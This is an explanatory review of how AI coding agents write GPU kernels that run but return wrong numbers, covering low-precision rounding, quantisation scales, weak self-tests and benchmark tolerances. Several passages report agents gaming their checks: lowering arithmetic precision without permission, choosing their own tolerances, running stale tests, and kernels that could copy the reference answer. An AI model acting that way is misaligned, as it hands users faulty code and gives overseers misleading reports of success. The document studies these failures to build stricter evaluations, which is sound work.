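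A more thorough solution is to test every setting before selecting one. TileLang, another language for writing GPU kernels, supports this in its autotuner. The programmer can supply a reference program, absolute and relative tolerances, and the largest share of values that may disagree. PyTorch 2.6 has a place for similar tolerances in its autotuning code, but its developers left it empty. Their comment in the source code published by Debian says "correctness checks struggle with fp16/tf32". TF32 is a format that NVIDIA GPUs use to speed up FP32 matrix multiplication by keeping fewer digits of each input.

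## Errors that appear only in low-precision number formats

A kernel with correct masks and a sound tuning setting can still return wrong numbers if it rounds too coarsely at one point. This mistake often makes no visible difference in FP32, but it can change the first digit of the result in FP16, BF16 or FP8.

### Where a kernel rounds

A simple FP8 matrix multiplication on AMD's developer blog uses the usual FP32 accumulator and BF16 output. Each thread converts its FP8 inputs to FP32 before multiplying them.

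Arithmetic on coarse FP8 inputs can still be accurate. An E4M3 number has four significant binary digits, so the product of two has at most eight, and FP32 can hold 24. Every product is therefore exact, and the kernel loses accuracy only in the additions and the final conversion. Rounding the original data to FP8 also loses accuracy, but that happens before the kernel starts. *ZYFA* (2026), which presents FP8 attention kernels for AMD GPUs, compares each kernel's output with a 64-bit calculation on the same FP8 inputs, so the difference is only the kernel's own error.

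By Shi's definition, a kernel is incorrect if it adds a rounding step that the specification does not list or accumulates in lower precision than the specification allows, even if its formula is right.

### Sums that stop growing

A long sum can stop growing in a low-precision accumulator. FP16, for example, has 11 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but only even numbers just above that. If a kernel repeatedly adds 1 to an FP16 total, the total reaches 2,048 and the next sum, 2,049, falls halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose 11th significant binary digit is zero, which is 2,048. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the total stays at 2,048.

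BF16 has only eight significant digits and stalls at 256. FP32 continues to 16,777,216.

| Ones added | FP32 total | FP16 total | BF16 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 256 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 256 |

All three kernels would pass a test that adds 200 numbers, but the two with low-precision accumulators would fail one that adds 4,096. The same error distorts RMS normalisation, which divides each row by its root mean square. For a row of 4,096 values that are all 1 or −1, the mean square should be 1. A BF16 accumulator gives 256 ÷ 4,096, or 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25, so every output is four times too large.

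A test with a long input can still miss this fault. If a kernel adds 4,096 values that are 1 or −1 at random, the total usually ends up within about a hundred of zero. BF16 represents every integer from −256 to 256 exactly, so a kernel that keeps its running total in BF16 will normally return the right answer. Tests often use random inputs centred on zero, which hide the error in a plain sum. Sums of squares or probabilities reveal it sooner because their terms are never negative.

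The order of addition can also hide a faulty BF16 accumulator. If the kernel splits 4,096 ones into 64 groups of 64, each subtotal is exact in BF16, and so is every running total of the subtotals. An agent that later changes the block size could expose the existing fault.

Even FP32 accumulators can lose small terms. Tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices, may cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Shi found that Triton's matrix-multiplication operation was biased towards zero on two NVIDIA GPUs. In a stress test on one of them, an A100, Shi added many small products to one more than sixteen million times as large, and the small products were lost from the total.

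### Scale factors

FP8 and 4-bit formats cover such a small range that a kernel usually has to rescale numbers before storing them. The largest E4M3 value is 448. To store 600, a kernel can divide it by a scale of 2 and round the resulting 300 to 288, the nearest E4M3 value. Multiplying 288 by the scale gives 576, an error of 4%. This conversion to a coarse format, usually with a scale, is called quantisation.

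Without the scale, 600 overflows. Some conversion routines then store 448, which is 25% too small. Others store NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to most later calculations that use it.

NaNs do not necessarily stop a program. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes an experiment with MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which each block of numbers shares a scale. Quantising a language model's output layer to this format turned the model's scores into NaNs. The generated text degenerated, but the run exited normally. Leaving that layer in BF16 removed the NaNs, though the paper does not establish their cause.

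Four-bit formats depend even more on their scales. Apart from the sign, each number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Shi describes two such formats, which give each small block of numbers its own scale:

| Format | Numbers per block | Block scale | Additional scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | A power of two | None |
| NVFP4 | 16 | An E4M3 number | One FP32 number for the whole tensor |

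If the largest number in an NVFP4 block is 12 and the scale is 2, the kernel stores 12 as 6. It stores a 0.4 in the same block as 0, because 0.4 ÷ 2 is 0.2, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5. Even a correct kernel has this rounding error, because it comes from the format. But if the kernel converts the stored 6 back using the next block's scale of 0.5 by mistake, it gets 3 instead of 12. An agent that assumed blocks of 32 when the data had blocks of 16 could cause this error in half the numbers, and the kernel would still run normally.

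Errors of this kind are often much larger than ordinary quantisation error. In the MXFP8 experiments, a check ran a layer on random inputs and compared its output with a BF16 calculation. Layers that worked correctly had a relative error of about 0.03 to 0.05. When the kernel read weights in an outdated memory layout, the error was around 1, as large as the output itself. The check flagged errors above 0.25, a threshold that easily separates the two cases.

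*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar fault in a model with 8-bit integer weights. An earlier experiment had changed the stored scales without recomputing the weights to match. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 157%. With the weights recomputed for the new scales, it rose by only 0.32%.

### Changes that are safe in FP16 but not in FP8

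FP16 kernels usually have no scales, and the format's largest value is 65,504. Tests in FP16 therefore leave several kinds of mistake undetected.

Code that converts an intermediate value to the input's format turns 1.06 into about 1.0596 if the input is FP16, but into 1 if the input is E4M3, an error of nearly 6%. Human programmers make this kind of mistake too. One of the historical bugs Shi studied was in Liger-Kernel, a library of Triton kernels. Its layer normalisation saved each row's statistics in the input's format instead of a more precise one.

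An agent can also break a kernel by moving the multiplication by a scale to the end of a sum. If all the numbers share one scale, the kernel can add them first and multiply once, which saves work. With block scales, it must multiply each block's subtotal by that block's scale before adding the results. If two blocks each add up to 10 and have scales of 2 and 0.5, the correct total is 20 + 5 = 25, but applying the first scale to the combined sum gives 40.

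Dividing by the scale after converting to FP8 can also cause overflow. A value of 600 becomes 448 or NaN in the conversion, and dividing afterward can't recover it. In FP16 the order would hardly matter.

Rounding the scale itself has a subtler effect, because every number that uses the scale gets the same error, and these errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Shi gives an example with 4,096 ones, each multiplied by 1 + 3/512. The correct sum is 4,120. If the kernel first rounds the multiplier to BF16, it becomes 1 + 4/512 and the sum is 4,128, which is 8 too high.

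Some misplaced roundings change the output too little for a tolerance test to detect. Chen planted five such faults in 8-bit integer matrix multiplications, including rounding the scales too early, rounding between two scale multiplications and multiplying the scales in a different order. The integer sums were exact, so only the steps after them could introduce an error. None of the faults moved any output by more than one BF16 step, the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Correct kernels can differ by that much, so a test that allows one step cannot catch these faults. Giving the kernels different inputs, by contrast, often moved outputs by dozens to thousands of steps.

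The moe_gemm kernel, which passed AMD's FP16 tests and failed the FP8 ones, fits this pattern, but Younesian and colleagues did not publish the exact cause. They mention rounding differences, which suggests that an extra rounding or a moved scale is more likely than an overflow. A tighter tolerance for FP8 is reasonable if the kernel and the reference read the same FP8 inputs, since the products are then exact. But a suitable tolerance also depends on the scale of the inputs. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system of kernel-writing agents, reports that this scale can change the error of the same matrix multiplication by many orders of magnitude.

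An FP8 kernel can still be acceptable when an approximation increases its error. *ZYFA* includes a shortcut that replaces an exponential with a single multiply-add. On 68 layers from real models, the shortcut increased the output error by 22–36% compared with the exact exponential, but the error was still, on average, about a quarter of that of the FP8 kernel in AITER, AMD's kernel library.

### Kernels that do not support a data type

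A kernel that stops with an error on FP8 inputs fails visibly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, describes such a case. The model's expert layers were 768 numbers wide. Splitting them across eight GPUs left 96 on each, but the FP8 code needed a multiple of 128, so the run could not proceed. The book attributes the failure to this engineering limit and draws no conclusion about FP8's accuracy.

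AMD's Triton kernel with mismatched types also belongs in this group, because the compiler reported the problem. A user who sees either error can switch to another format or kernel, but a kernel that multiplies by the wrong scale raises no error to warn them.

An attempt to fix an unsupported type can create a silent error. For instance, an agent might pad the 96 numbers to 128 and leave old data in the extra positions. The error message would disappear, but the sum would include the old data.

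### How well agents write quantised kernels

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that five AI systems each attempted six quantisation tasks, and none of the 30 attempts was correct. Ten of the kernels compiled: five from KernelAgent, three from GEAK and two from Claude. Five of the tasks used 8-bit weights and activations, and the sixth used 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The paper does not describe these as FP8 or FP4 tasks, so the result may not apply directly to those formats.

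The paper concludes that the models systematically misunderstood the numerical requirements. This is plausible, but ten compiled kernels are a small sample. In the benchmark's ordinary matrix-multiplication tasks, about a quarter of the kernels that compiled were correct. At that rate, all ten would fail by chance about 6% of the time. The evaluator also required the output's shape and data type to match exactly before it compared any numbers, so some of the ten may have failed without a numerical error.

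The test inputs were also demanding. In one of the two test modes, about one number in a thousand was 50 times its normal size. If the largest number in a matrix is 150, a single 8-bit scale for the whole matrix has steps of about 1.2, and most ordinary values round to −1.2, 0 or 1.2, so a kernel would need finer scales to preserve them. For most tasks, the evaluator allowed a relative error of only 5%, which is close to the error of some healthy layers in the MXFP8 experiment.

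Most of the systems were also weaker than current coding agents. GEAK and KernelAgent could revise their kernels but ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude had only one attempt and could not test its code.

Stronger agents have done much better on FP8 and FP4. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA had agents optimise 235 kernels, including 18 that use FP8 and 15 that use NVFP4. The evaluator compared the quantised kernels with NVIDIA's own matrix library or, if that was unavailable, an FP32 reference. It scored only passing kernels for speed, giving 0.5 for matching the PyTorch version and 1 for reaching the estimated hardware limit. The agents' best valid solutions to the 33 quantised problems had a median score of 0.757. Their task was easier in one respect, because they could use PyTorch's built-in functions, while Wang and colleagues banned ready-made quantisation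 functions. Lin and colleagues do not report how many attempts failed the numerical check.

They report that in 259 submissions, 6.4% of the total, the agent lowered the precision without permission by doing the arithmetic in a narrower format, such as FP16 instead of FP32, and converting the result back. This was the most common violation they flagged. They tightened the tolerances in response, but they allow narrower arithmetic if the input and output formats match and the result passes the stricter test.

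Later work extended these results to newer models and harder kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that an AI-written FP8 mixture-of-experts kernel ran 71 to 175 times as fast as a PyTorch reference on short inputs. *KernelArc* (August 2026) reports using Kimi K3 to optimise an NVFP4 attention kernel from NVIDIA's benchmark.

Speed figures like these do not measure how many wrong kernels the agents produced along the way. A benchmark from the company Wafer could help measure this. *Introducing KernelArena* (Arellano, 2026) describes six FP4 tasks in which a kernel's output must match the reference bit for bit. The announcement names four models in the first round, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but does not give their pass rates.

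## Why an agent's own checks miss these errors

One run on the right input would expose most of the autotuning and low-precision faults described so far. Agents run tests constantly, but some of their kernels still fail independent tests.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *JustGoal*, measured how often this happens when an agent has to build its own tests. They gave Claude Code an operation to speed up and access to an NVIDIA B200 GPU, but no test program, so the agent wrote its own code for checking and timing kernels. Afterwards they re-tested the finished kernels by the standards of two established kernel projects, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. The table gives the number of kernels that passed, out of those tested:

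| Model | One input size, four main operations | One input size, seven other operations | Every input size, four main operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Opus 5 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 12 of 12 | 22 of 26 | 5 of 5 |

In total, 14 of 87 (16%) failed. Some returned inaccurate numbers, some left out an output, and some crashed or did not build. The totals do not separate these groups, so the share of silent errors is below 16% by an unknown amount.

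### Inputs the agent did not try

The simplest reason an agent misses an error is that it tested too few inputs. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) describes KernelSeek, an agent that speeds up CUDA kernels while a person occasionally asks it short questions. An attention kernel it was writing passed all 40 of its test scenarios, and the agent considered the kernel finished. The person asked whether the scenarios covered the shapes and features that real programs use. The agent then adopted the operation's full set of 58 scenarios, and six failed. Outputs were off by a factor of 495 with attention sinks (an extra term in the softmax denominator) and by a factor of 103 with left padding (blank positions before a sequence starts). Neither fault had produced an error message. After six fixes, all 58 scenarios passed.

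The agent could have run the larger test at any time, but Oliaro and colleagues conclude that it had no reason to. AMD's moe_gemm kernel passed in FP16 but failed in FP8, which may be the same mistake involving data types instead of features.

Testing also takes time, which gives an agent with a deadline some reason to keep its tests short. The agent in *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) tries about 40 kernels an hour, and the correctness check takes 30 of the 90 seconds spent on each. A check that took ten times as long would cut the rate to about ten kernels an hour.

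### Untested edits and leftover state

An agent may test a kernel, tidy up the code and submit it without testing it again. This may have happened with a kernel that Opus 5 wrote for a mixture-of-experts layer in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The kernel had run correctly when the researchers timed it on three input sizes, but it failed on all 19 sizes in the later re-test because the code passed 27 parameters to a kernel that expected 36. The released files may have differed from the ones that ran earlier, or the surrounding software may have changed. The parameter mismatch caused a visible error, but a late edit that only changed the kernel's numerical output would not.

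Earlier runs can also affect a test. In another of these sessions, the agent's timing code reused a CUDA graph, a stored sequence of GPU operations, from a previous call with the same input addresses. Chen and colleagues list this as one reason the agents' own timings were generally too favourable. In a third session, the agent read milliseconds as microseconds.

Those two mistakes affected only the timings, but leftover state can also hide wrong numbers. PyTorch reuses memory that a program has released. Suppose a test computes the reference result, releases it and then runs a kernel that fails to write half of its output. If the kernel's output lands in the same memory, the unwritten half may still contain the reference's numbers, which would let the test pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench ran the reference before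 the agent's kernel, and warns that a kernel could be written to copy the answer. The same order could hide an accidental gap. Warm-up calls, as described earlier, can hide autotuning errors.

### Tests that repeat the kernel's mistake

If an agent misunderstands an operation and writes both the kernel and the test, both can contain the same error, and the kernel will pass. For example, layer normalisation subtracts each row's mean before rescaling the row. An agent that forgets this step will probably also leave it out of its reference code, so the kernel's output will match the reference.

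In a larger system like PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, such a mistake could enter through the specification. A language model first splits a PyTorch program into parts and writes a specification for each, including shapes and constants. Four workers then each write a kernel and a test for every part, and the system accepts the first kernel that passes its test. If the specification contains the wrong constant, a worker may copy it into both the kernel and the test, so the test would not catch the error.

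KernelFalcon partly protects against this with tests that compare each kernel with a PyTorch reference. After joining the parts, the system can also compare the result with the original program. PyTorch's developers report that this step exposes misunderstandings that the individual tests miss. But a language model writes the final test too, and the developers acknowledge that they trust it. The system passed all 250 KernelBench tasks, but that result depends partly on those tests being right.

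In their prompt, Chen and colleagues advised the agent to write a slow, simple FP32 version of the operation and check it against the existing kernel before using it to judge a new one. A step missing from the FP32 version would then show up as a large difference, provided the agent compared every output.

### A tolerance the agent chooses

The same prompt included instructions for how the agent should set its tolerance. The minimum was the difference between the existing kernel and the slow FP32 version, which the agent multiplied by a factor it chose. If that difference is 0.002, a factor of 2 allows an error of 0.004 and a factor of 10 allows 0.02. A new kernel with an error of 0.008 would then fail with a factor of 2 but pass with a factor of 10. Nothing outside the session prevented the agent from raising the factor or submitting a kernel that had failed.

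An agent can have a good reason to raise a test's error tolerance. When Chen and colleagues re-checked two sparse-attention kernels, the errors on one output exceeded the tolerance by 40–70%, although they were below 0.00001. The tolerance was tiny because the kernel used for comparison was almost exact on that output. An agent could sensibly raise the tolerance in such a case, but doing so could also hide a real fault.

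An agent could plausibly loosen a tolerance until a wrong kernel passes, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Younesian and colleagues report a case of this. Some of the kernels that might have passed this way were accurate. In one session that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the final kernel's errors were only 1.00 and 1.30 times those of the existing kernel.

### Why trying many kernels makes errors more likely

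Even a good test becomes less reliable when an agent uses it to choose among many candidates. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 2% of the wrong kernels it checks. The chance that it rejects all of 50 wrong kernels is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one. For a false-acceptance rate p and n wrong candidates, the formula is

P(at least one accepted) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

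| Wrong candidates | p = 0.1% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 300 | 26% | 99.8% |

The calculation assumes that each wrong kernel has a 2% chance of passing, regardless of what happens to the others. Real candidates are often near-copies. In one agent that Oliaro and colleagues built to work without human questions, 36 of 37 attempts at a fresh rewrite started from the same version. If all 50 candidates contain the same bug and the test result for that bug never varies, the chance that any of them passes is still only 2%. Feedback can raise the chance, because an agent that reads a failure message edits the kernel until that particular test passes. The 64% therefore illustrates the mechanism, and the true figure for a given agent could be well above or below it.

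The number of wrong candidates also varies. AutoKernel tries 300 to 400 kernels in a ten-hour run, and Oliaro and colleagues cite earlier work in which 30–55% of AI-generated CUDA candidates were incorrect. At the low end of both ranges, 90 kernels would be wrong, and at p = 2% the chance of accepting at least one would be 84%. But the agent that worked without questions produced only one kernel that failed its correctness test in 133 steps. Oliaro and colleagues see this as evidence that it took too few risks, and its best kernel ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3.

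Among the kernels that pass its checks, the agent keeps the fast ones. As in autotuning, this favours kernels that skip part of the computation. The agent then builds later versions from these kernels and may carry their faults forward.

Repeating a test can produce a false pass by chance, just as trying more candidates can. The agent without human questions once adopted an identical copy of its kernel as an improvement because one of 54 timings of the same code happened to exceed the noise margin. This can also happen with a correctness test if a kernel's output varies between runs. A kernel that fails half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

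Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency Through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* recommends timing the winning kernels again before the next round and keeping some tests hidden. The company found that without these and similar precautions, generating more kernels mostly produced more noise. A second correctness test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such tests each accept 2% of wrong kernels, only 0.04% pass both, and the chance of accepting at least one of 50 wrong kernels falls from 64% to 2%. Running the first test again on the same inputs usually adds nothing.

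### Safeguards in recent kernel agents

In AutoKernel, the agent edits only the file containing the kernel, and a fixed benchmark checks each new version. The system keeps a new version only if it passes every test and is more than 1% faster than the previous one. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. The final kernel therefore cannot contain an untested edit, and the agent cannot loosen the tolerance or drop an awkward input. For matrix multiplication, the benchmark covers eight main shapes and three data types, then tests difficult values and sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097.

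AMD's GEAK v4 also uses a fixed reference. To guard against leftover state, each agent works in its own copy of the code with a separate store of compiled files, and after the search, another agent validates the final result from the original starting point.

AKO4X, another system, belongs to the *AKO* family of tools. *AKO* is a project by TLAIC, a Beijing technology centre, that gives coding agents a structured place to work on kernels. According to Chen and colleagues, AKO4X checks for cheating and runs a sanitizer, a tool that looks for faults such as invalid memory accesses while a kernel runs. A kernel can have such a fault and still produce the right numbers in a test.

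A sanitizer does not detect a rounding mistake. Chen and colleagues re-tested two AKO4X kernels that select the highest-scoring items for an attention layer. Both round the scores to BF16 before choosing, so 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1 and the kernel can pick the lower-scoring item. These kernels, and a third by another developer, failed a strict FP32 check on nine of 18 input configurations. Whether they are wrong depends on whether the specification allows that rounding.

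In KDA, from a laboratory at MIT, Claude Code develops the kernel and OpenAI's Codex performs an acceptance check at each step. A different model may notice a misunderstanding that the first would repeat, although the two could also make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues rebuilt KDA's set-up as closely as they could from public material. In their version, the official evaluator ran during the session, and the agent could not submit a kernel that failed it. Every kernel from Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 passed the later re-test. Without this rule, nine of Opus 5's 12 single-size kernels for the same four operations had passed, as had all 12 of Fable 5.1's. The rule therefore seems to have helped Opus 5. Fable 5.1's only four failures without the rule were on the other seven operations, which the rebuilt KDA did not attempt. The perfect score is also less impressive because the re-test used largely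 the same standards as the evaluator the agent had already satisfied.

Whenever the agent tries to finish, a program in KernelSeek checks a stated goal, such as matching the original kernel's speed in every scenario with correct outputs. If any part of the goal is unmet, the program sends the agent back to work with a list of what is missing, which happened 59 times in the recorded sessions. Oliaro and colleagues advise setting the goal separately for each scenario, because an agent can otherwise raise the average by improving only the easy ones.

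They also advise against letting a language model decide whether the goal has been met if a program can calculate the answer. They report that the one time they used a model as judge, it accepted a premature claim of success, and a person overruled it after noticing that the kernel was still well below the target speed. Because that claim concerned speed, the case is only indirect evidence of how a model would judge wrong numbers. A calculated test can also miss errors. The attention kernel with the factor-of-495 error had passed all 40 scenarios, so a rule requiring those 40 to pass would have let the agent stop.

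### When the agent has the evaluator's test

Giving the agent the full evaluator removes most of the reasons its own checks and the independent test could give different results. If the agent runs the evaluator on its final kernel in a clean process, it tests the same inputs with the same tolerance and reference. Any remaining disagreement should come from kernels or tuning choices that vary between runs, or from differences in hardware and software.

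An agent that relies on the official evaluator misses the errors that the evaluator misses. In the rebuilt KDA experiment, three sparse-attention kernels by Opus 4.8 left out a required output, lse, which is the logarithm of the softmax denominator and can be used to combine partial attention results. The official evaluator accepted all three, and only the later re-test revealed the omission. Another Opus 4.8 kernel got three whole rows of the output wrong on a large input, apparently because of near-ties in choosing between experts. The evaluator passed it because it required only 90% of the values to match.

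Some KernelBench tasks had the same correct output for every test input, so they could not detect a kernel that ignored its input and returned that constant. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives two examples. One task takes the mean of a softmax, which is the same for any input because softmax values always add up to 1. The other subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero, which always gives zero because the test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The paper also reports a kernel that KernelBench had graded as correct although its threads read shared results without proper synchronisation.

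If an agent and its evaluator use the same test, the agent can run it hundreds of times without finding an error the test misses, and the evaluator will miss the error too. Their agreement is weak evidence that the kernel is correct, because both relied on the same test. Some evaluators keep part of the test hidden from the agent for this reason. Others may need a different kind of test, since a kernel can pass on its own and fail when combined with other AI-written kernels, as 26 of 71 did in *FastKernels*.

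## The view that an independent tolerance test on more shapes and data types is enough

Most of the mistakes described so far would fail an ordinary tolerance test on the right input. AMD's evaluator caught the faulty moe_gemm kernel by running it in FP8, and the attention kernel that Oliaro and colleagues studied failed once its test covered 58 scenarios instead of 40. Many people who build kernel benchmarks conclude from cases like these that they should keep the scoring away from the agent, test more shapes and data types, and leave the comparison simple.

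A simple comparison of outputs takes little time. In an example from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 takes an NVIDIA H100 at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading two such outputs to compare them takes about 0.02 milliseconds at the GPU's full memory bandwidth. Running the reference takes longer, but the evaluator can save the reference output and reuse it for every kernel.

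The comparison is also reproducible. Two laboratories that use the same inputs, reference and tolerance should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, unless the kernel's output varies between runs or its error is very close to the limit. The verdict does not depend on a language model's opinion, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept language models out of the program that checks correctness and speed.

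### How KernelBench's test changed

KernelBench originally ran each kernel on five random inputs of one shape, with atol and rtol both set to 0.01. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, re-examined the benchmark and dropped 43 of its tasks. Some had outputs so small that a kernel returning only zeros would have passed. Others gave nearly the same output for every random seed, or the same value along a whole axis. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found similar faults and estimated that KernelBench overstated agents' success at writing correct kernels by 31%.

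The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the faulty tasks in version 0.1 and replaced only those it considered beyond repair. Some tasks had multiplied their inputs by factors that made the outputs almost zero. Another applied a softmax after averaging everything into one number, so the answer was always 1. The recurrent networks had carried hidden state from one call to the next, and they now take it as an input and return it as an output.

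The new version can also draw test inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. Positive inputs would expose low-precision accumulators that stop growing during a long sum. But the normal distribution is still the default, so the others are used only if the person running the benchmark selects them.

KernelBench now sets its tolerances by data type, at 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. For an FP32 output near 1, the allowed error has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0002.

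### Broader tests in newer benchmarks

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests 210 operations on combinations of shape, data type, memory layout and options such as the axis of a sum. With three shapes, three data types, two layouts and two axes, one operation would need 36 tests, and a kernel has to pass them all. Memory layout matters because PyTorch can transpose a matrix without moving its numbers. A kernel written for matrices whose neighbouring elements are adjacent in memory will then read the wrong elements.

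The agents can run this test during their sessions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced correct kernels for 87% of the operations, compared with 41% for the same model with one attempt and no feedback.

KernelGenBench also adjusts its tolerance. The relative allowance is 0.00001 for FP32, 0.001 for FP16 and 0.016 for BF16. The absolute allowance is

atol = 0.0001 × D

where D is the number of terms added for each output, or 1 if the operation does not accumulate terms or normalises the result, as a mean does.

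For an FP32 matrix multiplication that adds 4,096 products per output, atol is therefore about 0.41. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, a typical output is around 64 in magnitude. A kernel that skipped the last product in every sum would shift nearly half of the outputs by more than 0.41, so it would fail. But a kernel that first rounded its FP32 inputs to FP16 would typically be off by only about 0.02, so it would pass, even though an unauthorised drop in precision was the violation Lin and colleagues flagged most often in NVIDIA's benchmark.

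Atrex-Bench, the Alibaba benchmark described in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, takes its 30 operations and 440 shapes from recordings of AI services in use. This partly answers the complaint that no test can cover every input, since a company mainly needs its kernels to work on the shapes it runs. The evaluator loads each finished kernel in a fresh environment and compares its output with the reference output on random and corner-case inputs. The kernel must pass with all five random seeds. The evaluator then times each shape in a separate process.

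Six models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had 683 failures across 2,640 combinations of model, operation and shape. In 257 of these failures, the kernel compiled, ran and returned a tensor of the right shape and data type but with wrong values. These make up 81% of the failures among kernels that compiled. The number of separate mistakes is probably smaller, because a faulty kernel can fail on many shapes and one operation has 56 shapes. The agents could see the reference code and the program that generated the inputs, so they could have run a similar comparison themselves.

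The hardest operations mostly combined FP8 quantisation with another step. An FP8 mixture-of-experts kernel passed in 22% of attempts, and normalisation fused with quantisation passed in 35%.

These benchmarks allow very different errors. The KernelGenBench rows in the table are for operations with D = 1:

| Benchmark and format | atol | rtol | Allowed error at 1 | Allowed error at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
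| KernelBench, original | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| KernelBench, current FP32 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| KernelGenBench, FP32 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.0001 |
| KernelGenBench, BF16 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.00012 |
| Atrex-Bench, all formats | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

A BF16 kernel that returns 0.97 instead of 1 would pass in Atrex-Bench and fail in KernelGenBench because the two benchmarks use different tolerances. A fixed tolerance makes verdicts reproducible within a benchmark, but someone still has to choose it.

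Zhang and colleagues test kernels on a wider set of inputs in a hidden test, then search for bugs in the kernels that pass. One AI system reads each kernel's code and the agent's session log and lists possible bugs, without running anything. Another then runs the kernel and tries to reproduce them. The researchers inspect every reproduced bug, but they keep kernels whose outputs are correct despite a fault, such as reading past the end of a buffer.

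After this search, they rejected 28 kernels for wrong results, crashes and similar faults, which gives a rough measure of how often kernels that pass a hidden test are faulty. With 28 models and 30 tasks, at most 840 kernels can have passed the hidden test, so at least 3.3% of those that passed failed on some allowed input. The true share is probably higher, because many of the 840 failed the hidden test and the search may have missed bugs.

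### Evidence that a tolerance can separate right from wrong

The best evidence for the benchmark builders' view comes from physics code. In September 2026, Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *GPUPhysBench*, had six coding agents write 50 GPU programs for simulating fluids, solids and granular materials. The agents received no reference outputs and no verdicts during their sessions, so they had to find their own ways of checking the numbers. Most of the evaluator's checks use the relative error over the whole output:

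‖g − r‖₂ / ‖r‖₂

where g is the agent's output, r is the reference output and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of x's elements. The checks apply this to the quantity that the program changes. If a particle at position 100 should move by 0.001 but stays where it is, the error is only 0.001% of its position but 100% of its movement.

Sun and colleagues set each tolerance above the differences they expected between correct FP32 programs and well below the effect of a plausible mistake. To test whether this gap existed, they rebuilt every reference with a compiler option that changes how it rounds most calculations, and planted 36 small mistakes in nine of the references, such as a missing term, a flipped sign or a badly handled boundary. The table gives each error as a multiple of the tolerance, so anything below 1 passes. The first three rows leave out five tasks that the evaluator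 checks in another way.

| Programs | Number | Typical error | Error closest to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| References with changed rounding | 45 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Agents' correct programs | 234 | 0.027 | 0.60 |
| Agents' failing programs | 27 | Over 100 for 25 of them | 2.2 |
| References with planted mistakes | 36 | About 1,600 | 1.7 |

Any limit between 0.6 and 1.7 times the chosen one would have given the same verdicts. Most of the error behind the 0.6 figure came from the reference, which had solved its equations only approximately. The two agents' programs closest to the limit on that task scored 0.18 and 0.29 against a more exact solution.

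The two failing programs nearest to the limit both had real bugs. One updated only the cells next to each particle when the specification required it to reach two cells away. Widening its loops reduced its error from 7.6 to 0.16. The other sometimes searched the same group of particles twice and so recorded some contacts twice.

Pooling the error over the whole output can hide a single bad value, though. One accepted program missed a collision very close to the end of an edge and returned a later one instead. Its other results matched the reference almost to the last digit, so its pooled error was only 0.57 of the tolerance. Sun and colleagues count the program as correct because the miss came from rounding. An element-by-element test, such as torch.allclose, would probably have rejected it.

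All 50 tasks use FP32, which makes correct and incorrect programs easier to tell apart. BF16 rounding is 65,536 times as coarse. If a typical correct program's error grew by that factor, it would rise from 0.027 to about 1,770 times the tolerance, as large as the error from a typical planted mistake. A kernel that adds in FP32 and rounds only its result to BF16 would have a much smaller error, but the gap between correct and incorrect programs would still narrow.

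The planted mistakes also changed what the program calculated or when it stopped, not how precisely it rounded. When Chen planted rounding faults in 8-bit matrix multiplications, none moved an output by more than one BF16 step. The two experiments suggest that a fixed tolerance is good at catching a wrong formula or a missed boundary but poor at telling forbidden rounding from permitted rounding.

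### What happens on unseen configurations

The hidden inputs in GPUPhysBench had almost the same sizes as the public ones and differed mainly in their data. In the main experiment, no program passed on the public inputs and failed on the hidden ones, and in four further runs only one did. Changing the configuration itself has a larger effect than changing the data.

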